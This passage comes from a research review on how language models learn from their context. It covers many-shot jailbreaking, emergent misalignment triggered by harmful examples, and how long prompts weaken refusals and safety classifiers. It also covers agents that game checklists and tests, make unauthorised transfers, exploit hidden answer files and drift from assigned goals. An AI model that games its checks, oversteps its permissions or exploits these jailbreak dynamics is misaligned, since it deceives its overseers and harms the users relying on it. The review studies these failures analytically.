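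Literal copying explains these results poorly. An answer about deception shares little with answers on other topics except stock opening phrases and a helpful tone. The discrimination examples did not work even though they presumably had the same phrases and tone, since the same process generated all the examples.

The results fit task learning much better. As in the Bayesian model, varied examples rule out the narrower behaviour. However, task representation and the selection of an existing behaviour would both produce this pattern, so the experiment cannot distinguish them.

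Similarity could still play a part. Excluding deception leaves only three categories, and one of the other two may be closer to deception than discrimination is. The mixture would then work because it contained better matches for fuzzy copying. The pattern repeats across categories, which makes similarity less likely to be the full explanation. A stricter test would compare the mixture with each remaining category on its own.

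### New speaker labels

Anil and colleagues also changed the speaker labels without changing what the speakers said. On the insults dataset, this shifted the intercept of the power law but left the slope about the same.

The selection account predicts the moved intercept, because safety training may tie polite behaviour to the format in which the model learned it. Anil and colleagues suggest a similar reason, that the new labels lie outside the data used for safety training. But this explanation is also compatible with copying and task representation, since neither account covers how well safety training carries over to unfamiliar text.

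The unchanged slope is more informative because it suggests that whatever the model picks up from additional examples does not depend on particular formatting tokens. This is evidence against copying that relies on the standard labels, but not against copying in general, since the new labels were also consistent within each prompt. Insults take far fewer examples to elicit than answers to policy-breaking requests, so the result may not hold for such requests.

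### Misaligned answers to unrelated questions

A more demanding test is whether harmful examples change a model's answers to harmless questions on other subjects. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. A model adapts to a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving reckless financial advice, and then behaves badly in areas the examples didn't cover. Researchers first observed this after fine-tuning. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin and colleagues) with showing that examples in a prompt can cause it without changing the weights.

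Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between safety and following the context. In support, they found that instructing the model to prioritize the context made the effect stronger. On this view, the model keeps its safety training, but the examples create a competing demand that it sometimes follows instead.

Liu and colleagues object that "context" is too vague a term here because it covers examples of how to respond, documents that make claims, and records of the assistant's earlier answers. Earlier experiments on emergent misalignment in prompts put harmful answers in repeated prompt-and-response blocks and left the last response empty. The model therefore read harmful text and was also cued to produce more of it, so those experiments could not show which of the two mattered.

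### The same answers as demonstrations and as documents

Liu and colleagues separated what the examples say from how they are presented by putting the same eight harmful answers in prompts in two ways. In the demonstration format, the answers followed users' questions in the assistant's role. In the document format, they appeared word for word as excerpts to consult, without the questions. The researchers drew ten separate sets of eight answers giving risky financial advice and ten giving reckless advice about extreme sports.

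After each set, they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 64 questions about wishes, philosophy, creative writing and some practical matters. Claude Opus 4.8 scored every answer from 0 to 100 for both alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

With financial advice, 30.6% of the answers were misaligned after demonstrations and 0.6% after documents. With sports advice, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%. The rate was higher after demonstrations in all ten sets in each domain. In one case, a user described feeling isolated after moving abroad. After demonstrations, the model recommended cutting off friends and family at home, but after documents with the same harmful answers, it recommended learning some of the language and building a community.

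Some of the 64 questions concerned money or physical risk, so the advice might have carried over directly. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 35 questions with no connection to finance, danger, health or crime. The rates hardly changed, at 28.6% against 1.1% for finance and 31.4% against 1.4% for sports. The gap also appeared with a new set of questions and four different prompt layouts. Human raters who checked 320 answers blind found nearly the same difference between demonstrations and documents as the model judge had.

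### An instruction to continue

Demonstrations and documents differ in several ways, including their headings, the users' questions and the empty slot at the end. To find out which differences mattered, Liu and colleagues presented the same eight financial answers in eight ways and collected 128 responses to each version.

| Presentation of the same harmful answers | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
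| Question-and-answer demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0.0% |
| Documents without their heading | 0.0% |
| Question-and-answer pairs labelled as negative examples | 0.0% |
| Question-and-answer pairs labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of earlier assistant answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in that style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

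Formatting the examples as questions and answers had almost no effect when the labels marked the pairs as something other than behaviour to follow. But an instruction to continue made even documents highly effective at producing misaligned responses. In a further experiment, the same instruction produced no misaligned responses when it accompanied safe advice of matching length, compared with 54.3% for harmful advice in both domains. Neither the harmful content nor the cue to continue it was enough alone.

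When Liu and colleagues gave Gemini only a written description of a misaligned persona instead of examples, the rate was 68.8% for finance and 42.2% for sports, higher than for demonstrations in the same experiment. This supports the selection account, in which the model could already behave this way and the eight examples were one way to elicit it.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether it matters who appears to have written the harmful text. They placed the answers either in the assistant's earlier turns or in the output of a software tool, and half the prompts also included the instruction to continue. The table shows the results for Gemini and xAI's Grok 4.1.

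| Model and domain | Assistant's turns, no instruction | Assistant's turns, with instruction | Tool output, no instruction | Tool output, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0.0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok, finance | 0.0% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Grok, sports | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

Gemini followed the instruction wherever the text came from, while Grok largely ignored it when the text was tool output. The difference for Grok is large but was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. If the difference is real, at least one model distinguishes its own past behavior from outside information.

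### Why mere exposure does not explain the effect

Documents caused less misalignment than demonstrations, even though they contained the same harmful sentences in the same order, so the presence of harmful text in the prompt does not by itself explain the effect. The model also gave misaligned answers that appeared nowhere in the prompt, so it could not have copied them word for word.

The basic comparison alone does not rule out copying. In demonstrations, the same response marker comes before every harmful answer and before the new one, so an induction head could attend to what followed the earlier markers. Documents lack this cue. Two other presentations help rule copying out. Documents with an instruction to continue had no such repeated markers and still produced the highest rate of misalignment. Question-and-answer pairs labelled as negative examples restored much of the demonstrations'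 layout but produced no misalignment.

A looser kind of copying, in which attention heads carry over a meaning such as recklessness, could affect answers to unrelated questions. But the documents also contained that meaning, so a copying account would need another process to determine when the model treats it as a guide to its own behaviour, and that process would provide most of the explanation.

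This evidence favours the few-shot meaning of in-context learning, but it is compatible with the idea that models respond to examples because they learned to predict text. A good text predictor would predict a dangerous answer after a series of dangerous answers, and a sensible one after a question accompanied by dubious documents. Liu and colleagues' results do count against one prediction-based account, in which harmful words make further harmful words more likely regardless of their role.

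Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following could also explain the results. A model that follows instructions should produce harmful advice when told to continue harmful advice, but not when told to continue safe advice. This explains the high rates with an explicit instruction, but it less easily explains why plain demonstrations raised the rate to about 30% without one. The model may have treated the pattern itself as an implied instruction, but that is close to learning a task from examples.

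Liu and colleagues also looked for the effect inside gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They found a direction in its activations that distinguished harmful text with a cue to continue from the other combinations. Pushing the activations along that direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour. Reducing the activations along it lowered the misalignment rate from 20.3% to between 12.5% and 18.8%, but random directions had effects of similar size. They conclude that the direction accompanies the behaviour but do not claim that it is the cause.

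### How far the result extends to many-shot jailbreaking

Liu and colleagues measured bad answers to harmless questions, whereas many-shot jailbreaking concerns compliance with harmful requests. A model could give reckless advice but still refuse harmful requests, or the reverse. One of their experiments is closer to the jailbreak because its questions were on the same topic as the harmful text. Gemini received a mixture of safe and harmful passages from a document search. When the prompt framed the passages neutrally, 1.0% of its answers about finance and 2.6% of those about sports were unsafe. When the prompt presented the same passages as behaviour to follow, the rates were 18.8% and 54.5%. Presentation therefore affects answers on the same topic too, although a model would not normally refuse these questions.

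The number of examples is a larger difference. The model saw eight harmful answers in the main experiment, while Anil and colleagues scaled their attack to hundreds of examples. Misalignment also did not grow with the number of examples as jailbreaking does. With financial advice, the misalignment rate among coherent answers was about 40% for two, four or eight demonstrations and 7.8% for 64, as Gemini refused more often. Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this test, so they cannot tell whether the number, the length or the particular examples caused the fall. Still, these results do not support the idea that misalignment and jailbreaking follow the same law.

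Many models also showed little or no effect. In a screening test, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, and Kimi K2.5 showed only a weak effect, mainly with false beliefs. Each screening result rests on 32 answers, so the test could have missed a weak effect. If the true rate were 10.9%, as for Grok with financial demonstrations, an independent sample of that size would contain no misaligned answers about 2.5% of the time. At Kimi's 6.2%, this would happen about 13% of the time. A range of open-weight Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent advantage for demonstrations even with 64 or 128 examples.

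*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) argues that rates of emergent misalignment depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds. Liu and colleagues varied all three and the gap remained, which answers much of this concern. But Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. Liu and colleagues' single score cannot show whether financial and sports examples produced the same kind of misconduct. If each produced its own kind, the models would be learning something narrower from the examples than general misalignment.

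### Context length apart from content

Adding examples also lengthens the prompt, so the scaling experiments on many-shot jailbreaking increase the number of examples and the context length together. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, report that context length affects models' safety behaviour independently of whether the content is harmful. If length accounts for much of the rise in compliance, the power law for jailbreaking would partly measure how well safety training holds up in long prompts, and learning from examples would play a smaller role than it appears to.

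Experiments on agents show that longer prompts can change how often models refuse, even without examples. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 random tokens to prompts from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks with harmless counterparts. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, but the paper gives two final figures, about 10% in the abstract and half the starting rate in the results. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length.

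Length also made these models worse at harmless tasks, so it did not simply make them more willing to cause harm. GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok's fell to zero. A model can refuse less often because it has lost track of the request, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the additional refusals had little to do with safety training. A successful many-shot jailbreak, by contrast, requires a coherent answer to the final request.

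The effect of length also depends on what fills the prompt. *LongSafety* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the context grew, but concludes that both content and length matter, to different degrees in different models. *LongGuard* (2026) examines safety classifiers, which are models that check text for harm. When harmless text surrounded a harmful passage, the classifiers' detection rate fell from 76% at about 250 tokens to 25% at 32,000. When the harmful passage was repeated instead, the rate at 32,000 tokens was 42 points higher than with harmless text. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution by harmless text. Dilution is unlikely to explain many-shot jailbreaking, because harmful examples make up nearly the whole prompt.

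Length cannot explain the differences found in two of the experiments described earlier. In the topic test, narrow and diverse examples had very different effects at the same number of shots, though their lengths should have been similar. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the eight financial answers came to only about 270 words, yet changing how they were presented moved the misalignment rate by 30 points.

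Prompt length could still contribute to the slope of the jailbreaking curve. To test this, researchers would need prompts of equal length that vary the number of harmful examples and fill the remaining space with harmless dialogues. Any rise that came from length alone would not support either meaning of in-context learning very well, because random tokens add length without demonstrating a task or helping a model predict its answer. A simpler explanation would be that developers did most of their safety training on short prompts.

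### Finding similar examples in a long prompt

A model could also find the few examples in a long prompt that are most like the new request and follow those. More examples would then help because they make a close match more likely, even if the model never learned a general task. This is close to fuzzy copying, and Halawi and colleagues found false induction heads that work in much this way.

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, argue that retrieval of this kind explains most of the benefit of very long prompts. They tested models of about seven billion parameters, mainly versions of Llama 2, on five harmless classification tasks and one summarisation task. In a version of Llama 2 with an 80,000-token context, going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised classification accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points.

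In one comparison, selecting the examples most similar to each query beat random selection by 51.5 points with one example but by only 4.9 points with 1,500. The task was to sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories. A large random set probably already contains some similar examples, so selecting for similarity adds little.

They also restricted attention so that each example could draw only on nearby examples and a block at the start, while the query could still attend to all of them. On the banking task, blocks of 50 examples reached 95% of the accuracy of full attention, so the model evidently did not need to combine all the examples into one detailed representation of the task before it reached the query. But with blocks of fewer than ten, accuracy was close to zero, so the examples were not fully independent.

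The attention experiment is weaker evidence about similarity than Bertsch and colleagues suggest. It shows that little long-range processing among examples is necessary, but the query could still either pick out similar examples or average over all of them. An averaging head like the one in Anil and colleagues' toy model would also work when long-range attention among examples is restricted. The evidence for retrieval comes mainly from the comparison of selection methods, which is ambiguous too, because random examples would also do nearly as well as similar ones if the model were learning a general task.

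Other work on long prompts leaves the same ambiguity. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) concludes from 18 datasets that collecting enough examples matters more than choosing the best ones. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) finds random examples nearly as effective as similar ones in long prompts, and recommends adding only a few similar ones.

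Removing similar examples is a better test of whether a model relies on close matches than adding them. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, removed either the 10% of examples most similar to the query or the 10% least similar, and compared the model's performance. If the model relies on close matches, removing the most similar examples should lower performance more. It did for classification, even when replacement examples preserved the same labels. For mathematics, summarisation and most other reasoning tasks, it made little difference which set they removed. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) likewise finds that choosing examples by similarity of meaning fails for reasoning tasks.

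Bertsch and colleagues' conclusion may therefore apply mainly to classification, as they caution. The yes-or-no personality questions in the jailbreaking experiments resemble classification, and a model might answer them by finding similar questions. A written answer to a harmful request is more like summarisation, where similar examples mattered little. Recognising a task also does not seem to depend on finding similar examples. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) found that models recognised the task on three datasets without similar examples in the prompt. On two others, where recognition was poor, adding similar examples did not improve it.

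Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling 1,000 examples changed fewer than half as many predictions as shuffling ten, which is consistent with mathematical models of many-shot learning based on averages or accumulated evidence. But grouping examples by label lowered accuracy by 25.7 points on a task with 151 categories and 1,169 examples. A simple average or product doesn't depend on order, so it can't explain this drop. The language model probably encodes each example partly by contrast with its neighbours, and sorting by label removes that contrast.

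Anil and colleagues' topic experiment resembles a removal test for harmful requests. Excluding the whole deception category removed the examples most likely to match a request about deception, and the jailbreak still worked if the remaining examples were diverse. Retrieval can explain why the discrimination examples failed, since none closely matched the request, but it less easily explains why the mixture succeeded. A more direct test would remove either the most or the least similar examples from a mixed prompt, as Zou and colleagues did for harmless tasks. If the slope stayed the same in both cases, similarity would matter little to how the jailbreak grows. If the slope flattened only when the closest examples were missing, retrieval would be a much larger part of the explanation.

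## Reward hacking and goal shifts in agents with long contexts

The attacker writes the examples in a many-shot jailbreak, whereas an agent writes much of its own context, because each of its actions goes into the prompt for the next one, along with test results, scores and messages. This record resembles a few-shot prompt because it presents past situations and responses before a new situation. But nobody chose those responses as examples to follow, and the agent can also use the record as information about its task.

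Such a record could lead to misbehaviour in at least three ways. The model could imitate its earlier outputs, whatever their results. It could compare the scores of its attempts and infer what earns a high one, which would be few-shot learning with scores in place of answers. Or it could reason from the task and the latest feedback that a shortcut would satisfy the stated objective, as it might after reading a one-paragraph description of the situation. This reasoning uses the context but does not require repeated text or a set of examples, so it does not fit either established meaning of in-context learning well.

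Changing the record should separate the three explanations. The table gives the results to expect if one of them is the main cause.

| Change to the record | Imitation of earlier outputs | Inference from scored attempts | Reasoning about the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores removed or shuffled | Little change | Large loss of effect | Loss only if the model no longer knows it is failing |
| Attempts replaced with a written summary | Large loss | Small loss if the summary keeps the scores | Little change |
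| Only honest attempts, all with low scores | More honest attempts | Gaming only if differences among the scores point to it | Gaming possible |
| No earlier attempts | No effect | No effect | Gaming possible if the shortcut is visible |

### Feedback loops

*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which a model's output changes something in the world and the model responds to that change in its next output. In output refinement, the model keeps revising one product. For example, a model that rewrites its tweets to attract more engagement also makes them more toxic. In policy refinement, the model changes its course of action. An agent that has to pay a bill might receive an error about insufficient funds, then move money from another account without permission. Larger models and better prompts did not remove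 the effect.

The two examples may have different causes. A model that sees its old tweets alongside their engagement scores could be imitating the tweets, learning from the scores or reasoning about what provokes people. In the payment example, a single error message is enough to trigger the unauthorised transfer. The context contains no earlier transfer of that kind to imitate and no set of scored attempts to compare, so reasoning about the objective is the most natural explanation.

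### Gaming a checklist after reflection

McKee-Reid and colleagues compared single attempts with their cycle of attempt, score and reflection, using four OpenAI models from 2024. In the checklist task, GPT-4o mini never gamed the checklist in 10,000 single attempts, but did so in 2% of runs with reflection. GPT-4o gamed it in 0.2% of single attempts. With reflection, models other than GPT-4o mini gamed it in up to 97% of runs, and more capable models tended to find the strategy more often and in fewer rounds.

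The increase is too large to come from extra attempts alone, so something in the context made later attempts different from the first. If GPT-4o mini never succeeded in 10,000 tries, its true success rate is probably below 0.03% per try, and ten independent tries would produce a success in at most about 0.3% of runs.

Imitation is also a poor explanation. Each run ended as soon as an attempt earned a high reward, which only gaming could earn in these tasks. So when the model first succeeded at gaming, its context held no successful example of it, though it could have held a failed attempt. If the earlier attempts were all honest, imitating them would have produced another honest attempt.

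Two possible explanations remain, inference from scores and reasoning about the objective. The transcripts suggest reasoning, at least in some runs. In one, the model reported honestly that the checklist was incomplete, received a low reward, wrote a plan to deceive the user and carried it out. However, McKee-Reid and colleagues describe their examples as cherry-picked, and they had already fine-tuned this model on two simpler specification-gaming tasks. In other transcripts, the model seemed to be trying to finish the remaining work, although it had been told in the prompt that it was too late.

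Comparing the full cycle with single attempts cannot show which part of the cycle mattered. Asking a model how to earn a higher reward may lead it to a shortcut even without a record of earlier attempts. Repeating the cycle with reflections but false scores, or with true scores but no reflections, would separate these possibilities.

With reflection but no fine-tuning, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini found the gaming strategy in four of the five tasks, but never in the most serious one, where a model has to edit its own reward function. GPT-4o mini did this only after McKee-Reid and colleagues fine-tuned it on successful attempts from earlier tasks, and then very rarely.

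### Coding agents that optimise test scores

Coding agents often work in longer loops, writing, testing and revising a program many times. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an ICLR 2026 study, compared scores on tests the agents could see with scores on hidden tests. It covered three frontier models and five agent designs, and counted an optimisation as reward hacking if it improved the visible score but not the hidden one. This happened in 73.8% of optimisations on KernelBench, where agents speed up programs for graphics processors, and in 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems. The hacking rate rose from 26.4% at 10 steps to 57.8% at 100 steps.

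Over those 100 steps, the record gets longer, but the program also changes. The software around the model may keep only the versions that score well. This selection can favour programs that exploit the visible tests even if the model learns nothing from its context.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) compared different ways of running this loop. They gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden tests combined them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining and grouping tables separately, while a hidden test required both in one query. One search method repeatedly built on the version with the best visible score, while another kept revising a single version without selecting among alternatives. The typical gap between visible and hidden scores grew in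 longer searches under both methods, so it can grow without selection.

However, the gap measures more than deliberate gaming. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, but an agent that tries honestly and fails to make its features work together also gets a gap. In SpecBench, weaker models had larger gaps, whereas McKee-Reid and colleagues found more gaming in stronger models. This difference suggests that honest failures are common in SpecBench. The two experiments are probably measuring different mixtures of incompetence and gaming.

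Repeated selection by score does not inevitably produce the rising rates of reward hacking seen in the other coding experiments. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a process that repeatedly rewrites the software around a model and selects new versions by score. Along one line of successive versions, reward hacking declined on 38 test cases from a type of task not used for selection.

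### Do models learn from the scores?

None of these experiments removed only the scores. Research on in-context reinforcement learning, in which a model improves from a record of attempts and rewards without any change to its weights, does include this control.

In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) showed models only their raw attempts and rewards, with no reflections. The tasks were short programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, and a text game about elementary science. Qwen-3.5-9B did better with a record of earlier attempts than without one, but it improved about as much when the rewards were random or missing. Reversing the rewards, so that the best attempts appeared worst, lowered performance only slightly on the programming problems.

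In a second test, six models saw the same fixed set of attempts with true, reversed or random rewards. Of 360 combinations of model and problem, 213 showed no improvement from the attempts, 133 improved without needing the true rewards, and only 14 did best with the true rewards. The count of 14 somewhat understates the role of rewards, because the 133 include ties, where reversed or random rewards did just as well and the true rewards may have had no room to help.

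Kwon and colleagues also measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B wrote the same program again. The table shows this for the worst and the best of ten earlier attempts at each problem.

| What the prompt contained | Worst attempt repeated | Best attempt repeated |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
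| The same, with this attempt's reward reversed | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Showing the model an attempt made it more likely to repeat that attempt, even if the attempt had failed. When the model saw the ten attempts without rewards, 34.3% of its new programs matched one of them, compared with 16.3% when it saw only the problem. The rate was still about 27% when every attempt was marked as a failure, and about 30% when the model was told to try a different direction. It fell to about 12% when written summaries replaced the attempts.

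By one estimate, the effect of a reward is only about 14% as large as the effect of showing an attempt. This figure comes from log probabilities and uses the worst attempt as its reference. The repetition rates for the best attempt suggest a larger role for reward. Showing that attempt raised its repetition rate by 0.7 percentage points, and adding the true rewards raised it by another 1.2. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list had a larger effect than either, raising its repetition rate from 3.0% to 13.2%. The simplest averaging and Bayesian models cannot produce this order effect.

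Kwon and colleagues conclude that learning from raw attempts is a special case of in-context learning. They compare rewards to the labels in Min and colleagues' experiments, where random labels did little harm. The measurements by Kwon and colleagues also fit the first meaning of in-context learning, because seeing an attempt lowered the model's loss on that same text. Loss fell by 0.416 per token for the worst attempt, which makes a typical token about 1.5 times as likely if the loss uses natural logarithms. The model could produce this effect by copying, without inferring anything about the task.

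The quality of the attempts also mattered little. On the programming problems, the average score was 0.245 with real attempts from the model's own history and 0.243 with the same attempts after their middle lines were shuffled. It fell to 0.122 with attempts at a different problem. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the record must contain attempts at the same task. The evidence for this is weaker in the science game, where the score was −43.0 with attempts at another task and −42.2 with the model's own history.

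### When scores do matter

Two other studies found that rewards matter. In *Reward Is Enough* (2025), performance dropped when the researchers set all rewards to zero, and also when they kept only the three most recent attempts. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) found a much sharper effect on the five classification datasets that Bertsch and colleagues used for many-shot learning. The model guessed a label for each new text and was then told whether the guess was right. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the banking questions rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. Models hardly improved when rewards were removed or reversed.

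The type of task probably explains much of the disagreement. Kwon and colleagues' models repeatedly attempted the same problem, and an earlier program can be useful even without a score. Monea and colleagues' models faced a new question each time and had up to 150 labels to choose from. A model can learn little from past guesses without knowing which were right.

Monea and colleagues also used the rewards to filter guesses before the model saw them. They got the best results by keeping only correct guesses in the prompt, which made it an ordinary few-shot prompt whose examples the model had written itself. The simplest version of their method did not learn effectively when the prompt kept every guess. A version that showed a random sample of past guesses still learned something even when wrong guesses were included. The models could therefore use scores, but they learned poorly from mistakes.

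Evidence also suggests that rewards can affect a model's internal representations. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) examined transformers that learn to navigate grids and mazes from their context. Reward information sometimes moved the rewarded location further from the others in the model's internal representation. However, navigating a small maze is very different from gaming a checklist.

Feedback can also contain more than a score, since a failed test can show a coding model which output was expected. *COBALT* found that even the latest models at the time remained sensitive to incorrect tests. Reasoning about the objective explains this sensitivity directly, and the result is consistent with Kwon and colleagues' finding that models made little use of scores.

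### Why a hack recurs

Imitation could explain why a model keeps using a hack, but it cannot easily explain the first use. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hid solution files and software bugs in simple games and automatically recorded whether agents exploited them. In one experiment, agents played ten consecutive games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with all previous games in their context and the answer to each game in a file they could find. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games before first using the file, then almost always used it again. Two other models never used it.

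Roth and colleagues found that the hacking rate after an earlier hack was much higher than the overall rate, and they call hacking "addictive". Their comparison does not show that one hack causes the next, because the same difference would appear if some runs were more prone to hacking throughout. An agent that has found the answer file also knows where to look next time, so it can use the file again without imitating its earlier behavior. To separate habit from knowledge, researchers could tell an agent about the file at the start of a run and compare it with an agent that had already used the file.

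Another of their experiments more clearly supports the explanation that agents reason about the objective. They varied the difficulty of three games and gave each agent only one game, so its context contained no previous games. Most models hacked more often as the games became harder. Agents therefore do not need a record of earlier hacks to hack more often, although they could still be responding to their failures within the game.

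Some reasoning transcripts also show models acknowledging the rules before breaking them. Such transcripts are useful but incomplete evidence. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), agents sometimes submitted code containing a hack that their written reasoning omitted or presented as legitimate. So a transcript without a plan to cheat does not show that the model was only imitating its earlier outputs.

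Agents can imitate honest failures in their context as well as hacks. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents built on small language models repeated software calls they had just seen fail, because the earlier attempts in their context pushed them towards repetition. A context with only honest attempts might therefore delay the first hack, while one with a successful hack would make another more likely.

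Reasoning about the objective has the most direct support as an explanation of how a model starts reward hacking. There is direct evidence of imitation in ordinary programming tasks, but we can only infer that it explains repeated hacks. There is also direct evidence that models learn from scores in classification, but extending this to reward hacking is an analogy until researchers alter the scores in an experiment like the checklist task. The comparison with many-shot jailbreaking is weakest for the first hack, because the model has no examples of the harmful behaviour to follow.

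### Goal drift in a trading simulation

A goal shift can begin with a much more consistent pattern, since an agent may have spent dozens of steps pursuing the wrong objective. Arike and colleagues measured two kinds of drift in their trading simulation. Drift through action measures how far the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal falls below the share in a baseline run. If an agent invests 80% of its budget in low-emission companies without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. Uninvested money also counts against the agent. Drift through inaction measures how much of the agent's final portfolio remains in shares it should have sold, again compared with a baseline. Both scores run from zero to one, and a change in the right direction counts as zero.

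The four models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all released in 2024. When the prompt simply stated the goal, pressure from news and emails led to action scores of 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal, where higher scores mean more drift. The two strongest models drifted most from the profit goal, with scores above 0.9. A more forceful prompt, which described the goal as the agent's "one and only goal", greatly reduced drift in all four models.

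That prompt was not enough when the agent had to switch goals. In a second setting, the agent pursued profit as a temporary step, then had to recognise that this phase was over and return to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never showed drift through action in 240 runs, even after a profit phase of 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually bought the right shares after the switch but increasingly failed to sell the old ones.

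Imitation could explain the difference between the two settings. Repeating earlier decisions helps an agent resist pressure when its goal stays the same, but after a temporary phase with a different goal, it leads the agent to keep pursuing that goal.

### Distance from the instruction or a pattern of behaviour?

Arike and colleagues tested this explanation against a simpler one, that an agent loses track of its instructions as they get further back in the context. They replaced the temporary phase with a message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower than after a real temporary phase and grew only slightly with length. The one exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell shares.

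To test imitation, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies, tool calls and tool outputs with random strings. An agent that copied these strings could not trade, so it received the maximum drift score. Drift increased with the number of random replies, and the agents that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to drift most here. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with four models. Arike and colleagues call the evidence "suggestive" at one point but later describe pattern-matching as the primary mechanism.

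The first test is fairly good evidence against distance alone. The second shows that agents can copy a long pattern, but not that copying caused the original drift. An agent that produces nonsense has stopped functioning, whereas one with real goal drift trades competently for the wrong purpose. Random strings are also the kind of text that induction heads copy word for word. An agent that continues a policy of buying profitable shares has to apply it to new prices and sometimes to new companies, which requires something closer to task representation or fuzzy copying.

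They also gave agents each other's records of the temporary phase. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record than from its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed some drift through action when it continued from GPT-4o mini's record, which it had never done with its own. Most of the individual differences were not statistically significant, and the two models still drifted by very different amounts whichever record they received. Both the record and the model seem to affect drift.

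### Drift taken over from another agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, researchers made this exchange of records the main test and used newer models. They measured drift at each step, so an agent could recover:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in line with the goal − money against it) / total budget

An agent scores 0 if all its money is in the right shares, 0.5 if its money is split evenly between right and wrong shares, and 1 if all its money is in the wrong shares.

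Under pressure from news and emails alone, every model except GPT-4o mini showed zero or near-zero goal drift for 30 steps. Other models then continued, for ten steps, a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure in their own runs, moved further from the goal. Models that reason at length before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the goal consistently.

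This is an intervention on the agent's history, so it is better evidence than a correlation between long contexts and drift. However, the new model inherited a portfolio as well as a record of behaviour. In a related experiment, GPT-4o mini completed a temporary phase of 32 steps and ten further steps before another model took over. Most of the new models identified the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the old shares. Their drift scores therefore partly reflect a failure to undo GPT-4o mini's decisions. A clearer instruction to reinvest existing holdings removed the drift in GPT-5-mini, which suggests that it had misunderstood the task rather than adopted another goal.

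The researchers also tested whether a model follows its own past behaviour. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, they changed the goal in its original instructions to low emissions without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, though Claude did much better when it could reason first. Agents nearly always followed one goal or the other completely. This could mean that the record of past actions selects one of two policies, but an agent that copied its own first move after the change would also follow one goal completely.

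A record of past actions seems to influence some models differently from an explicit instruction, as one would expect if they treat it as a set of examples. Ordinary instruction following does not explain these results. When a user's message directly contradicted the goal in the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, yet it was among the models most affected by a history of drift. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user's message but adapted readily when their original instructions changed.

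The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages and patient deaths pushed it to consider medical need. When models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent under such pressure, only Qwen3-235B retained notable drift. The researchers suggest this may be because sorting a queue is simpler than trading, or because models have preferences between the competing values. The new model also inherits no shares to sell, so a smaller effect would be expected if inherited holdings caused some of the drift in the trading simulation.

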